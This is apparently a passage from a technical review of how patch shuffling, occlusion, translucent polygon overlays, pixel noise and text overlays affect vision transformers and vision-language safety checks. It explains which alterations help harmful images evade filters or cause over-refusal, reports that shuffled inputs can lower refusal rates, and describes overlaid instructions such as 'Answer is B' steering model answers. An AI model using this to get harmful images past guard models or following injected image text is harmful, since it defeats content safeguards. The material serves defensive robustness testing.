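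The table below shows these cuts on PaliGemma 2's 224-pixel image and its 16 by 16 patch grid. The last column gives the share of neighbouring patch pairs separated by a cut.

| Blocks | Possible orders | Side of a block in pixels | Neighbouring patches with a cut between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 24 | 112 | 7% |
| 4 × 4 | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 56 | 20% |
| 8 × 8 | 1.3 × 10⁸⁹ | 28 | 47% |
| 16 × 16 | 8.6 × 10⁵⁰⁶ | 14 | 100% |

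A 4 by 4 shuffle looks chaotic to a person, but it leaves four out of five neighbouring pairs of patches side by side.

### What survives and what is lost

Patch shuffling preserves colour and texture best. A 4 by 4 shuffle cuts a 224-pixel-square image into 56-pixel blocks, and fur, brickwork and skin look much the same in one block as in the whole photograph. Small objects often stay intact too. An object 20 pixels square has about a 50% chance of missing every cut, but one more than 56 pixels wide or tall is always cut.

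Patch shuffling destroys the layout of the scene and the outlines of large objects. It may also cut through words in the image and put the pieces of a sentence in the wrong order. Each cut adds a straight edge between blocks that weren't next to each other in the original image.

For a safety check, the loss of layout matters most when the harm depends on how the things in an image relate to each other. A photograph of a cook slicing bread and one of a man threatening somebody with a knife have many parts in common. After a fine shuffle, people may be unable to tell the two apart, so a check that passes the second image has not necessarily made an error. If a banned symbol is small enough to fit in one block, people can still see it after the shuffle, so passing that image is more clearly an error.

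### Why transformers can tolerate a new order

The tolerance of transformers has a mathematical basis. Write the image as a matrix X with one row for each of its N tokens. Self-attention multiplies X by three learned matrices to get Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K and V = XW_V, and then computes

A(X) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of the vectors. Entry (i, j) of QKᵀ measures how well token i matches token j. The softmax function turns each row of these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and each token's output is the weighted average of the rows of V.

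Now let P be a permutation matrix, so that PX has the same rows as X in a different order. Q, K and V become PQ, PK and PV, which gives

A(PX) = softmax(PQKᵀPᵀ/√d) PV = P softmax(QKᵀ/√d) PᵀPV = P·A(X)

P can move outside the softmax because softmax handles each row separately, and reordering a row's entries doesn't change their sum. PᵀP then cancels because it reorders the tokens and puts them back. Each token therefore gets the same output as before, but in a new position. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) gives the same proof and calls this property permutation equivariance.

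The small network in each layer processes one token at a time, so it has the same property, and so does a whole stack of layers. If a classifier averages the N outputs at the end, it adds the same vectors in a different order, so its answer doesn't change. *Cracking Instance Jigsaw Puzzles* (2025), which deals with microscope slides, extends the result to methods that use attention to weight the tokens before adding them.

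### Where the argument fails

The proof assumes that the tokens carry no position encodings, but real encoders add them. After a shuffle along the patch borders, the encoder's input is PXE + p instead of XE + p, where X now holds the flattened patches and p the table of position encodings. Some rearranging gives

PXE + p = P(XE + Pᵀp)

The right-hand side is the original image with its position encodings shuffled. An aligned shuffle therefore has exactly the same effect as giving the original patches the wrong positions. *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision* (2020) proves more generally that self-attention with absolute position encodings is not permutation-equivariant.

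With a learned table, every patch in a block that has moved gets the wrong position vector. Shuffling disrupts rotary encodings a little less, because two patches in the same block keep the same offset and the encoding treats that pair as before. The benefit is small because only about 6% of all pairs of patches share a block in a 4 by 4 shuffle, and most of the other pairs get a new offset.

The proof also requires every token to attend to every other. Some encoders save compute by letting each token attend only to its neighbours, and shuffling changes those neighbours. Most language models let a token attend only to earlier ones, so the order of the image tokens matters in them too. *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025) found that patch order affected the accuracy of networks built for long sequences, including Mamba and Longformer. A learned order raised accuracy by up to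 3.01% on ImageNet and 13.35% on a set of satellite images.

Shuffling blocks that don't line up with the patch grid creates a separate problem by changing which pixels share a patch. A 4 by 4 cut of a 224-pixel image gives blocks four patches wide. A 3 by 3 cut gives blocks 5⅓ patches wide, so a block that moves one column over lands a third of a patch off the grid. Nearly every patch inside it then holds a different set of pixels, much as happens in the sideways shifts that Rosenfeld and colleagues tested.

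Resizing can spoil the alignment too. LLaVA-1.5 pads an image to a square and shrinks it to 336 pixels. If a photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high is first cut into a 4 by 4 grid, and the padding is equal above and below, the vertical cuts land on patch borders, but two of the three horizontal cuts each run through the middle of a row of patches. The same shuffle can therefore be aligned for a square picture and misaligned for a wide one, so a test that includes both shapes mixes the effects of aligned and misaligned shuffling.

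### Recognition without layout

Researchers knew before vision transformers that a network can classify photographs without using their layout. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, introduced BagNet, a convolutional network that scores each label separately in small windows of the image, then averages the scores over all windows, ignoring their positions. With 33-pixel windows, the correct label was among its top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. With 17-pixel windows, this fell to 80.5%, about as good as AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012.

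Some of the windows that contributed most to BagNet's recognition of the tench, a large fish, showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. A safety classifier could pick up similar cues, such as a studio backdrop common in one kind of banned image. It would then tolerate shuffling well, but by relying on the backdrop rather than the banned content.

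Block shuffling can affect even a BagNet, because its windows overlap and many cross the boundaries between blocks. When a 224-pixel image is cut into a 4 by 4 grid, only about a quarter of the 33-pixel windows lie wholly inside one block. For 17-pixel windows, the share is about 59%.

Brendel and Bethge faced the same difficulty when scrambling images for VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network, so they used texture synthesis, which generates a new picture with the same local patterns in different places. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the pictures much harder to recognise. Brendel and Bethge also masked separate parts of images and found that VGG-16 hardly combined evidence from parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks combined more evidence from distant parts, so later models probably use layout more than the VGG-16 result suggests.

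In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested block shuffling on vision transformers trained on ordinary photographs. They made most block sizes whole multiples of the patch size to keep each patch intact. One network with 16-pixel patches correctly classified 84.1% of unaltered ImageNet pictures and 57.8% after a shuffle with 32-pixel blocks, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing.

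This result fills a gap left by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, whose encoder lost only about three points when they trained it without position encodings. Qin and colleagues' network had learned to use positions, and it lost 26 points when given wrong ones. The two experiments used different amounts of labelled data, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is in the direction we would expect from the algebra.

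Accuracy fell to 32.9% with 24-pixel blocks, which don't align with the encoder's 16-pixel patches, so five in nine patches contain pieces of two or more blocks. Qin and colleagues take the drop as partial evidence that alignment between blocks and patches helps the network. However, 24-pixel blocks are also smaller, which alone should lower accuracy. A run with 16-pixel blocks, which are smaller still but aligned, would separate the two explanations. A comparable convolutional network scored only 9.2% on the 24-pixel shuffle.

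Qin and colleagues describe many of the shuffled pictures as unrecognisable to people. They judged this by looking at examples and report no test with human participants. Their claim that people don't use the features that survive shuffling rests on this judgement. They call these features "non-robust" because a network they trained only on shuffled images fell further behind a normal network when the style of the pictures changed. It classified 79.1% of ordinary pictures correctly, five points below the normal network, but scored 17 points below it on ImageNet-R, a set of cartoons, paintings and other artistic versions of the same objects.

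Their remedy, patch-based negative augmentation, teaches the network not to rely on such features. Training minimises

L = L_ordinary + λ · L_shuffled

The training loss adds a second term to the usual error on intact pictures. In one version, this term, weighted by λ, penalises the network for giving labels unequal probabilities when a picture is shuffled. In another, it pushes the predictions for the intact and shuffled pictures apart. Similar training used patches rotated in place or filled in from the border of the image.

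Adding shuffled pictures improved accuracy slightly. It rose from 74.6% to 77.0% on a corrupted version of CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, and from 38.7% to 39.6% on ImageNet-R for a network that had trained on a larger collection. Accuracy on the shuffled pictures dropped almost to chance, as Qin and colleagues intended.

A safety classifier trained this way would also stop recognising shuffled harmful images. That would be harmless for images cut so finely that nobody can tell what they show. But a coarse shuffle can leave a weapon whole inside one block, and the training would make the classifier miss it. Whether to train a check to ignore shuffled images or to recognise them therefore depends on how recognisable their content remains to people, which Qin and colleagues didn't measure.

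### Training on shuffled images

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, report much higher scores on shuffled images, but for a different task. They used four image generators, including FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512, to make pictures from the same prompts, and trained a convolutional network, ResNet-50, to identify which generator made each picture. It was correct on all 3,200 test pictures. They then shuffled both the training and test pictures and trained a new network for each block size.

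| Side of a block in pixels | Generator named correctly |
|---|---|
| No shuffling | 100.00% |
| 32 | 99.43% |
| 16 | 97.02% |
| 8 | 92.49% |

Guessing would give 25%. The signs of a generator therefore lie mostly in fine local detail, and arrangement adds little. Other results from the same study support this. A small network given only 38 texture measurements reached 99.76%, while one given only object outlines reached 59.50%.

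These scores don't show how well a classifier trained on ordinary images would handle shuffled ones. The network was trained on thousands of shuffled images, so it could learn to ignore their layout and the seams between patches. A deployed safety check usually has no such training. Qin and colleagues' 57.8% is closer to that situation than the 99.43% is, but the tasks and networks differ too much for the gap between the two numbers to measure the benefit of training on shuffled images.

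Identifying the generator also requires very little image information. When Peng and colleagues shrank the pictures to 2 by 2 pixels, too few to show what a picture depicts, a network trained on them still identified the generator 84.74% of the time. The study shows that information can survive shuffling and that a network can be trained to use it, but recognising a harmful scene may require the image's layout, which isn't needed to identify a generator.

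### Vision-language models on shuffled images

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested complete vision-language models that had not been trained on shuffled images. They cut photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, into 4 by 4 blocks, shuffled the blocks, and asked the models to pick the main object from a list. They also tested edge maps, which are line drawings that keep an object's outline but remove its colour and texture. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results don't describe current models.

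| Model | Original | 4 × 4 shuffle | Edge map |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.5% | 65.2% | 52.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68.1% | 66.5% | 53.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 60.0% | 53.0% | 50.1% |

The two LLaVA models lost about two points from shuffling and fifteen from the edge maps. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the models rely on texture more than shape. The results are consistent with this, but the comparison is uneven because a 4 by 4 shuffle leaves much of the shape inside each block, whereas an edge map removes all colour, texture and background.

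The prompt wording may also have lowered the models' scores. The example prompt in the paper asks for the "central object", but a shuffle can move that object to a corner and something else to the middle. A model that answered the question literally would be marked wrong. This could explain part of InstructBLIP's seven-point drop.

Chandhok and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vision encoder's output to find out where in the model the loss arose. For LLaVA-1.5, the classifiers' accuracy fell from 76.9% to 72.5% under shuffling, a larger drop than in the model's written answers. The smaller drop in the answers doesn't necessarily mean the model is robust, because the language model was already failing to use some of the information in the encoder's output.

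In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran each image unshuffled through LLaVA-1.5's encoder, then randomly reordered the 576 resulting tokens before passing them to the language model. Accuracy fell by 0.85 points on VQAv2, a general set of questions about photographs, and by 0.2 points on POPE, which tests whether models can tell if an object is present. The largest loss was 2.74 points, on GQA, which has more questions about how objects relate.

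Qi and colleagues infer that the language model treats the image as a "bag of tokens". They suggest that the image vectors, often ten to a hundred times longer than the text vectors, drown out the position signal. A simpler explanation is that the encoder had already mixed position information into every token, so a token from the top left still carried some of that information after it was moved. The tests may also require little knowledge of layout. When the researchers retrained the model to receive the whole image as a single token, its score fell by at most 8.5%. Neither result is strong evidence about the effect of shuffling the image itself, because that also gives the encoder the wrong positions.

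A model that tolerates shuffled images may still be unable to restore them. *Agentic Jigsaw Interaction Learning for Enhancing Visual Perception and Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could restore 300 shuffled images. Without special training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B put all four blocks of a 2 by 2 puzzle in the right place only 9.5% of the time, compared with 4.2% for picking one of the 24 possible orders at random. The much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro also struggled. Fur and one ear are evidently enough for a model to name a dog, even if it can't say where the ear belongs, but a sentence cut into four pieces may have no clear meaning until someone puts the pieces in order.

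None of these experiments measured refusals. Researchers reported in 2025 that a model may still understand a harmful input after shuffling but refuse it less often, perhaps because safety training rarely includes shuffled inputs. High accuracy on shuffled photographs therefore doesn't show that a model is safe, and could mean that it can still use harmful content. A test has to give the model the same shuffled image twice, once with a question about what it shows and once with a request the model should refuse. If the model describes the image correctly but still complies with the request, the fault lies in its safety training.

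## Occlusion, overlaid polygons and pixel noise

Unlike patch shuffling, occlusion, polygon overlays and pixel noise change the content of an image's patches but not their positions. They therefore change only the first term of the sum xᵢE + pᵢ.

The three changes damage that term in different ways. Occlusion removes evidence by covering part of the image with an opaque shape. A polygon overlay hides or weakens evidence and adds edges and coloured regions that don't belong to the scene. Independent pixel noise adds a separate random amount to each pixel, which disturbs every patch slightly without hiding any particular region.

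### How shapes and noise change the tokens

Image software usually draws a translucent shape by mixing its colour with the picture beneath it. A pixel of value x becomes

x′ = (1 − αm)x + αmc

where m is 1 inside the shape and 0 outside it, c is the shape's colour, and α is its opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). At α = 1, x drops out of the formula inside the shape, and the content there is gone. At any lower opacity, someone who knew α and c could work backwards to the original, apart from rounding errors. A model that fails on a translucent shape is therefore mostly failing to use information that is still in the image.

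A half-opaque shape weakens the real edges inside it and adds a false one along its border. For example, if a shape with a colour value of 30 (on the usual scale of 0 to 255) covers two neighbouring pixels with values of 200 and 80, they become 115 and 55, and the difference between them halves. If both pixels have a value of 200 and the shape covers only one, that pixel becomes 115, so a flat area now has an edge of 85 levels.

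Multiplying by the matrix E preserves this kind of mixture. For a patch that lies wholly inside the shape,

x′E = (1 − α)xE + αcE

where c now stands for a patch filled with the shape's colour. All patches under shapes of one colour move towards the same vector cE, which makes them more alike. A patch on the border also picks up the pattern of the new edge, and nothing in its token marks that edge as belonging to an overlay rather than to an object in the scene.

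Noise partly cancels out within a patch. Noise with a standard deviation of 25 levels typically moves the average of one colour channel over the patch's 196 pixels by only 25/√196, or about 1.8. A translucent shape that darkens every pixel by 25 moves the average by 25. Both changes have a mean squared error of 625, so a pixel-based similarity score would be the same for both.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) includes a small check of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, on 100 images. Noise changed 2.9% of the model's answers, blur changed 8.0%, and shifts in brightness and contrast changed at most 1.8%. The low figure for noise fits the averaging argument, but another experiment in the paper doesn't. Noise made only of fine detail, which averaging should cancel most, changed answers as often as noise that varies slowly across broad areas. The matrix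 E also responds to fine patterns within a patch, and averaging doesn't protect those from noise.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a paper on compressed models, cites a finding by Bao and colleagues that common corruptions such as noise shrink the spread of CLIP's image vectors, both within a class of images and between classes. This would make it harder for a classifier such as Q16, which compares those vectors with two fixed ones, to separate safe images from unsafe ones.

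Some tests blend noise into the picture instead of adding it. *Seeing without Looking* (2026), which examines whether benchmarks really require vision, uses

I′ = (1 − p)I + pN

where I is the image, N is random noise and p is 0.5, 0.75 or 1. This is the formula for a translucent shape, with a random pattern for its colour and a mask that covers the whole image. At p = 0.5 it halves the contrast of the picture as well as adding noise, so an accuracy loss under this test combines two effects.

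### Covered area and damage

Ten solid bands, each 4 pixels high and running the full width, cover 18% of a 224 × 224-pixel image (10 × 4 × 224 = 8,960 of 50,176 pixels). Each band lies inside a different row of patches. A single solid square about 95 pixels on a side covers the same area.

| | Ten bands | One square |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels covered | 18% | 18% |
| Patches touched, out of 256 | 160 | 49 to 64 |
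| Patches covered completely | 0 | 25 to 36 |
| Length of new edges in pixels | 4,480 | about 380 |

The ranges for the square depend on how it lines up with the patch grid. The bands change about three times as many tokens as the square and add about twelve times as much edge, but 71% of every patch they touch stays visible. The square covers some patches completely and does not touch most of the others.

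Whether the square or the ten bands do more damage depends on the content. A square covering a banned symbol 40 pixels across removes it, so a safety check that passes the image has made no error. The ten bands leave about four-fifths of the same symbol visible, so people would still recognise it. But a single band could cover a whole line of text 4 pixels tall.

An occluder's position matters as much as its shape. When placed at random, the 95-pixel square always overlaps a 40-pixel symbol at the centre of the image and hides it completely about 19% of the time. It overlaps the same symbol in a corner less than 10% of the time. Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so a random occluder is more likely to cover the subject of a photograph than a symbol in the corner of a meme.

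*Vision Checklist* (Du, Legastelois and colleagues, 2022) built this distinction into an early test kit for image classifiers. The kit replaces patches with a plain background, choosing them either at random or from the centre or outer part of the image. Another test uses an algorithm to find the regions that a model's prediction depends on, then fills them in. In one example, a vision transformer still recognised a cougar after the centre of the image was replaced, so the centre is only a rough guide to where the evidence is.

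*LIBERO-Occ* (2026) tests vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, with chosen parts of the scene hidden. When obstacles hid the object that the robot had to pick up, most models' success rates fell sharply between light and heavy occlusion. Several models failed almost completely when heavy occlusion hid the place where the object had to go. The size of these losses may not carry over to safety checks, which, unlike robot tasks, don't require locating things precisely.

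The black rectangles in *Seeing without Looking* always cover the top half of the image first, then the bottom-left quarter as well, then the whole image. This makes the test easy to repeat, but a model can keep a high score at 75% coverage simply because the object was in the bottom-right quarter, which is still visible.

*CAPTURe* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can infer what an obstacle hides. Models see objects arranged in a regular pattern, such as rows of cups, with part of the pattern covered, and have to count all the objects, including the hidden ones. GPT-4o, InternVL2, Molmo and Qwen2-VL, all from 2024, made errors even without an obstacle and more errors with one. Telling the models where the hidden objects were improved their counts, which suggests that part of the difficulty was working out what the obstacle hid. A safety check involves a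 similar task when an image shows half of a slogan or a hand gripping something just out of view. Whether it should flag such an image is partly a policy decision, because people also have to guess what is hidden.

### The 2023 image-obfuscation benchmark

In 2023, Stimberg and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind published a benchmark designed to imitate the altered images that people upload to get around content filters. It predates current vision-language models and tests image classifiers on ImageNet photographs, with no harmful content. It is still useful because it includes translucent overlays and triangles, and measures whether training on some alterations helps classifiers handle others.

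The benchmark alters images in 22 ways, including colour changes, warps, overlays and pasting one picture into another. Nobody may train on the three held-out changes: a coloured pattern laid over a grey version of the image, the image pasted in perspective into another photograph, and low-contrast triangles.

The triangles divide the image into three kinds of area and reduce the contrast in each by a different factor. Lowering contrast usually means shifting every pixel towards a common grey, which is the same as laying a translucent grey shape over the area. The result is therefore much like overlaying grey polygons at three opacities.

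Stimberg and colleagues set the strength of each change by searching for the settings that most hurt the performance of BiT, a large ResNet-based network. They then chose milder settings wherever the images failed their 50-image legibility check. They also merged 207 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 16 broad classes, such as dog, car and bottle, to make recognition easier.

Stimberg and colleagues also estimated the share of hopeless images by combining models. The best single model, a vision transformer, correctly classified about 62% of images under all three held-out changes. Counting an image as correct when any of the best models from five families gets it right raises the figure to 86.9%, and using all 38 pretrained models raises it to 95.1%. Because adding models also adds lucky guesses, they more cautiously estimate that a score above 80% is realistic, so much of the 38% failure rate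 came from the models rather than from lost content. But this shows only that some network could recognise the images, and the shuffling experiments suggest that a network may recognise an image that people can't.

Triangles were the hardest of the 22 changes for the ordinary ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. The perspective change was the hardest for vision transformers and for two newer convolutional families, BiT and ConvNeXt, so convolution alone doesn't explain why triangles were hardest for the ResNets. BiT and ConvNeXt models differ from the ordinary ResNets in size, and many were trained on a much larger version of ImageNet. Either difference could explain the result.

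Some errors show that altering an image can add false evidence. A ResNet-50 labelled many unrelated pictures as clocks after a change, which training may include, that squeezes the image in perspective and fills the rest of the frame with black. Stimberg and colleagues suggest that a bright shape on a dark background resembles a clock on a wall. When images were covered with texture, the same network labelled them as elephants, probably because some of the textures were grey and wrinkled. In a safety check, this kind of false evidence could hide a weapon or cause a false alarm.

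The scores also depend on how the benchmark weights classes. More than half of the images show dogs, so Stimberg and colleagues gave each of the 16 classes equal weight. Without this weighting, the best CLIP model's accuracy under all three held-out changes falls from 55.5% to 28.8%. The same problem affects a test on harmful images if most of them belong to one category.

### From trained changes to new ones

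Vision transformers trained on the 19 other changes reached over 90% accuracy on every one of them, and accuracy on unaltered images didn't suffer. The benefit for the held-out changes was much smaller. A ResNet-200 trained on all 19 did worse on the held-out changes than larger models trained only on unaltered images. As more changes were added to the training set, accuracy on the held-out changes jumped when a new change resembled one of them and otherwise stayed flat.

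The carry-over was uneven. In the vision transformer, training on the other changes clearly helped with triangles and coloured patterns but not with the perspective change. The effect could also depend on direction. Training on images pasted into other photographs raised accuracy by more than 30 points on images pasted over blurred copies of themselves, but training in the reverse direction raised it by less than 10.

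The blending formula explains why the training method MixUp did well on overlays. MixUp averages two training images pixel by pixel, which amounts to laying one translucent picture over another, and trains the network to predict both labels. In a comparison of seven standard training methods that don't use the benchmark's changes, MixUp gave the largest overall gain and did best on overlaid icons, photographs and text. CutMix, which instead pastes a rectangle from one image into another, did best on images pasted into photographs.

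Stimberg and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with optimised perturbations, here limited to 4 levels out of 255 per pixel. Accuracy on the held-out changes fell, which is less surprising given that a half-opaque shape can change a pixel by more than 100 levels. But when the network had otherwise trained only on unaltered images, adversarial training significantly improved accuracy on seven of the other 19 changes, including overlaid text, overlaid icons and rotated blocks, so the paper's conclusion that it does not help is too broad.

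### Grids of translucent polygons

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tests shapes that look more like polygon noise. It covers ImageNet photographs with regular grids of translucent polygons in a fixed set of colours, each polygon containing smaller copies of itself. Another set of masks uses circles and imitates the patterns in hCaptcha, a service that asks website visitors to prove they are human. None of these masks places shapes at random.

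Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models. For each, they measured the share of correctly classified images that the model got wrong after the change, which is the classifier equivalent of an evasion rate. The table shows five of the models. CLIP and SigLIP are encoders of the kind many vision-language models use. PaliGemma is a complete vision-language model, but the team read its answer through a single added layer rather than from its text.

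| Model | Random contrast change | 4 × 4 triangles, 25% opaque | 4 × 4 triangles, 50% opaque | 7 × 7 triangles, 50% opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.8% | 33.7% | 92.2% | 99.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 3.9% | 17.1% | 38.5% | 68.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L-14 (OpenAI) | 5.1% | 18.9% | 32.4% | 43.7% |
| SigLIP SO400 | 3.3% | 7.9% | 16.5% | 27.9% |
| DINOv2-G | 0.8% | 3.8% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

A triangle that is 25% opaque reduces the contrast beneath it by a quarter. The random contrast change multiplies all pixel values by a factor between 0.1 and 1.9, so it often reduces contrast much further, yet it caused few errors. Weaker contrast alone therefore can't explain the errors the triangles caused, and the added edges and colours are more likely causes. The last two columns also suggest that edges matter, because the finer grid caused more errors than the coarser one in every model in the table. If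 both grids cover a similar share of the picture, the finer one has about 1.75 times as much edge.

### Model size and training data

Zimmerli and colleagues fitted the average failure rate over six groups of changes, of which the masks are two, to the size of the model and of its training set. With D for the number of training images and M for the number of parameters, the separate fits are

failure rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀ D

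failure rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀ M

Ten times as much data thus goes with a failure rate about 3 points lower, and a model ten times as large with one about 13 points lower. But large models usually train on large datasets, so the first fit gives data some of the credit that belongs to size. Fitting both together gives

failure rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀ D − 12.53 log₁₀ M

For models of equal size, ten times as much data now improves results by less than half a point. Readers could easily mistake the 3-point figure in the abstract for the benefit of data alone.

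The content of the training data may matter more than its size. DINOv2-G had the lowest overall failure rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million selected images, while the large SigLIP models came close after training on about 155 times as many. Selection can also increase failures. One CLIP model, trained on two billion filtered image-caption pairs, failed less often than another with the same architecture under faint circles (15.0% against 23.2%) but more often under heavy ones (87.7% against 83.0%). Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter removed pictures of partly hidden objects, which is plausible, but they didn't check the training images for this.

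PaliGemma is an exception to the size trend. The fit for model size predicts a failure rate of about 14% for its 2.9 billion parameters, but its errors on four of the six groups would bring its average to 24% even if it made none on the other two. Most of PaliGemma's parameters are in its language model. Its vision encoder has about 400 million, and the fit predicts a failure rate of 26% for a model of that size. A larger language model may therefore add little protection against changes to the image, though a single case can't establish this.

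### Legibility under the masks

Six people also took a legibility test on pictures covered by a hexagon grid, which was usually the hardest of the polygon grids. They sorted 25 pictures at each opacity into ten very different classes, such as church, parachute and French horn. The models had the same ten options but saw the full set of pictures.

| Opacity | People | ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-B-16 | DINOv2-B | ResNet-50 trained on triangles |
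|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25% | 97.3% | 89.3% | 96.3% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| 38% | 96.0% | 52.1% | 87.4% | 95.8% | 97.4% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 26.2% | 69.1% | 86.5% | 87.2% |

Most pictures remain legible under the masks, and the ordinary ResNet-50 fails on many that people can recognise. Zimmerli and colleagues' figures contradict their conclusion that people consistently outperformed all the models. Two of the models in the table did better than the participants at 25% opacity, and the specially trained ResNet-50 still did better at 38%. Each level had only 150 answers, so small differences between people and models are unreliable.

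Using ten classes also made the task much easier than the main test, which used all 1,000 ImageNet labels. With the same hexagons at 50% opacity, DINOv2-B failed on 60.2% of previously correct images in the main test but had an error rate of only 13.5% with ten classes. Many of its failures in the main test may have been confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of dog, which people might also confuse under a mask. A legibility control is valid only if people answer the same question as the model. Safety checks usually require coarse distinctions, more like telling a church from a parachute than telling two terrier breeds apart.

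The last column of the table comes from an experiment on whether training with one kind of overlay helps with others. Zimmerli and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for three more epochs, or passes through the data, with faint triangles over half of the images. The network then also handled darker shapes, polygons with 5 and 20 sides, and grids turned by 45 degrees. Its failure rates on the 5- and 20-sided shapes stayed below 16%, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% for the ordinary network. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 80% to between 75% and 77% for the retrained networks.

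Failures did rise when the shapes came in a colour scheme that the network hadn't seen, and training on two colour schemes only partly solved the problem. A possible reason, based on the algebra, is that a new shape in a familiar colour still pulls the patches inside it towards the same vector cE, whereas a new colour pulls them in a new direction. This agrees with Stimberg and colleagues' finding that training helps most with changes that resemble those in the training set. A defence trained on polygons of a few colours could therefore look much stronger in a test with those colours than it would in use.

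### Empty boxes and readable text

A vision-language model may read text in an overlay. Image classifiers can't follow written instructions, so the studies above provide little evidence about this. Wani and colleagues separated the effect of covering an image from that of adding text. They placed the same box on each image in three versions: empty, filled with random characters, and containing a short phrase such as "Answer is B". The models answered multiple-choice questions from SeedBench. The table gives the share of altered images on which the answer changed, with small sideways shifts for comparison.

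| Model | Shift of up to 16 pixels | Empty box | Random characters | "Answer is …" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.2% | 4.3% | 6.4% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.7% | 8.4% | 12.4% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 14.5% | 14.8% | 19.8% | 31.6% |

In Qwen3-VL-2B, the empty box accounts for 4.3 points, the letter shapes add 2.1 and the readable instruction adds 12.8, so most of the damage came from the instruction's content. The empty box had a larger relative effect in Gemma 3 12B, where it alone changed almost half as many answers as the instruction did.

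The 19.2% is not an error rate, because Wani and colleagues always had the instruction point to an answer the model had not chosen, which was sometimes the correct one. The figure to compare with an evasion rate is 10.7%, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong.

An empty box changed about as many answers as a small shift did, even though the shift wrapped the image around and hid nothing. This suggests that many of the changes had little to do with lost evidence. The models probably had almost no preference between answers on those questions, so any small disturbance could change their choice. In Gemma 3 4B, the box turned 186 right answers wrong and 193 wrong answers right, which supports this view. These counts need some caution because they imply a starting accuracy of 23%, while Wani and colleagues report 47% elsewhere in the paper.

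### Stable answers and moving representations

Wani and colleagues also compared the vectors in the models' last layer before and after each change, measuring the movement as a share of the typical distance between two unrelated images. In Qwen3-VL-2B, a small shift moved the vectors by 4% of that distance and a text overlay by 78%. About four in five answers stayed the same under the overlay, so looking only at the answers would greatly understate how much had changed inside the model.

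The 78% is an extreme case. The same calculation for Gemma 3 4B gives 18% for a text overlay and 9% for an empty box. The measure also uses vectors from the words of the model's reply, so it rises even when only the wording of the answer changes. Wani and colleagues rely more on vectors taken just before the reply begins. For these vectors, the cosine similarity between the original and the text-overlaid image was 0.87 in Qwen3-VL-2B and 0.96 in Gemma 3 4B, both clearly lower than the 0.98 to 0.99 for small shifts.

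A simpler warning sign is the margin, the gap in log-probability between the model's chosen answer and the runner-up:

margin = log p(chosen answer) − log p(runner-up)

For a guard model, the equivalent is the gap between its scores for "unsafe" and "safe". Like a continuous risk score, this gap shows when a change has brought a decision close to failure without reversing it.

Larger models weren't more consistent in these tests. Gemma 3 12B was more accurate than the 4B version but changed its answer more often under every alteration, including the empty box. Zimmerli and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models failed less. The two studies measure different things, since Wani and colleagues also count changes to answers that were wrong from the start. Their multiple-choice questions are also more likely to produce near-ties between answers than object labelling is. The models Wani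 and colleagues compare within each family differ mainly in the language model, which fits the weak result for PaliGemma. Operators can't safely assume that a larger guard model will handle overlays better.

In another of their experiments, Qwen3-VL-2B answered "no" to nearly every question on POPE, an object-presence test, when it received a blank image. Altering real images also made it answer "no" more often, so it reported fewer objects that weren't there but missed more that were. Altered images might likewise push a guard model towards the verdict it gives on a blank image. If that verdict is "safe", heavy occlusion will tend to let unsafe content through, and if it is "unsafe", heavy occlusion will tend to cause over-refusal. Running the guard on a plain black image with the same policy and request is an easy way to find out which error to expect.

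### Random polygons in safety tests

A literature search found no study that isolates the effect of randomly drawn polygons on a safety check, though researchers have tested safety classifiers with pixel noise, and others have optimised the colours of polygons against a model. In one of the closest studies, Saxena and colleagues include occlusion at three strengths but score multiple-choice answers. Another, *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026), examines refusals but degrades the images with heavy blur, which removes fine detail everywhere and adds no edges.

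Such a test could use the blending formula to separate the possible causes. Each set of random polygons would appear on the same harmful and harmless images in four versions:

- solid, which removes evidence and adds edges;
- translucent, which weakens evidence and adds edges;
- translucent with heavily blurred borders, which keeps most of the tint but removes the sharp edges;
- replaced by pixel noise with the same mean squared error.

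If a guard model fails on the second version but not the third, false edges are the likely cause. If it fails on both, the colours matter more. If it fails only on the solid version, the cause is probably missing evidence, and people would then have to judge how many of those images still show anything harmful.

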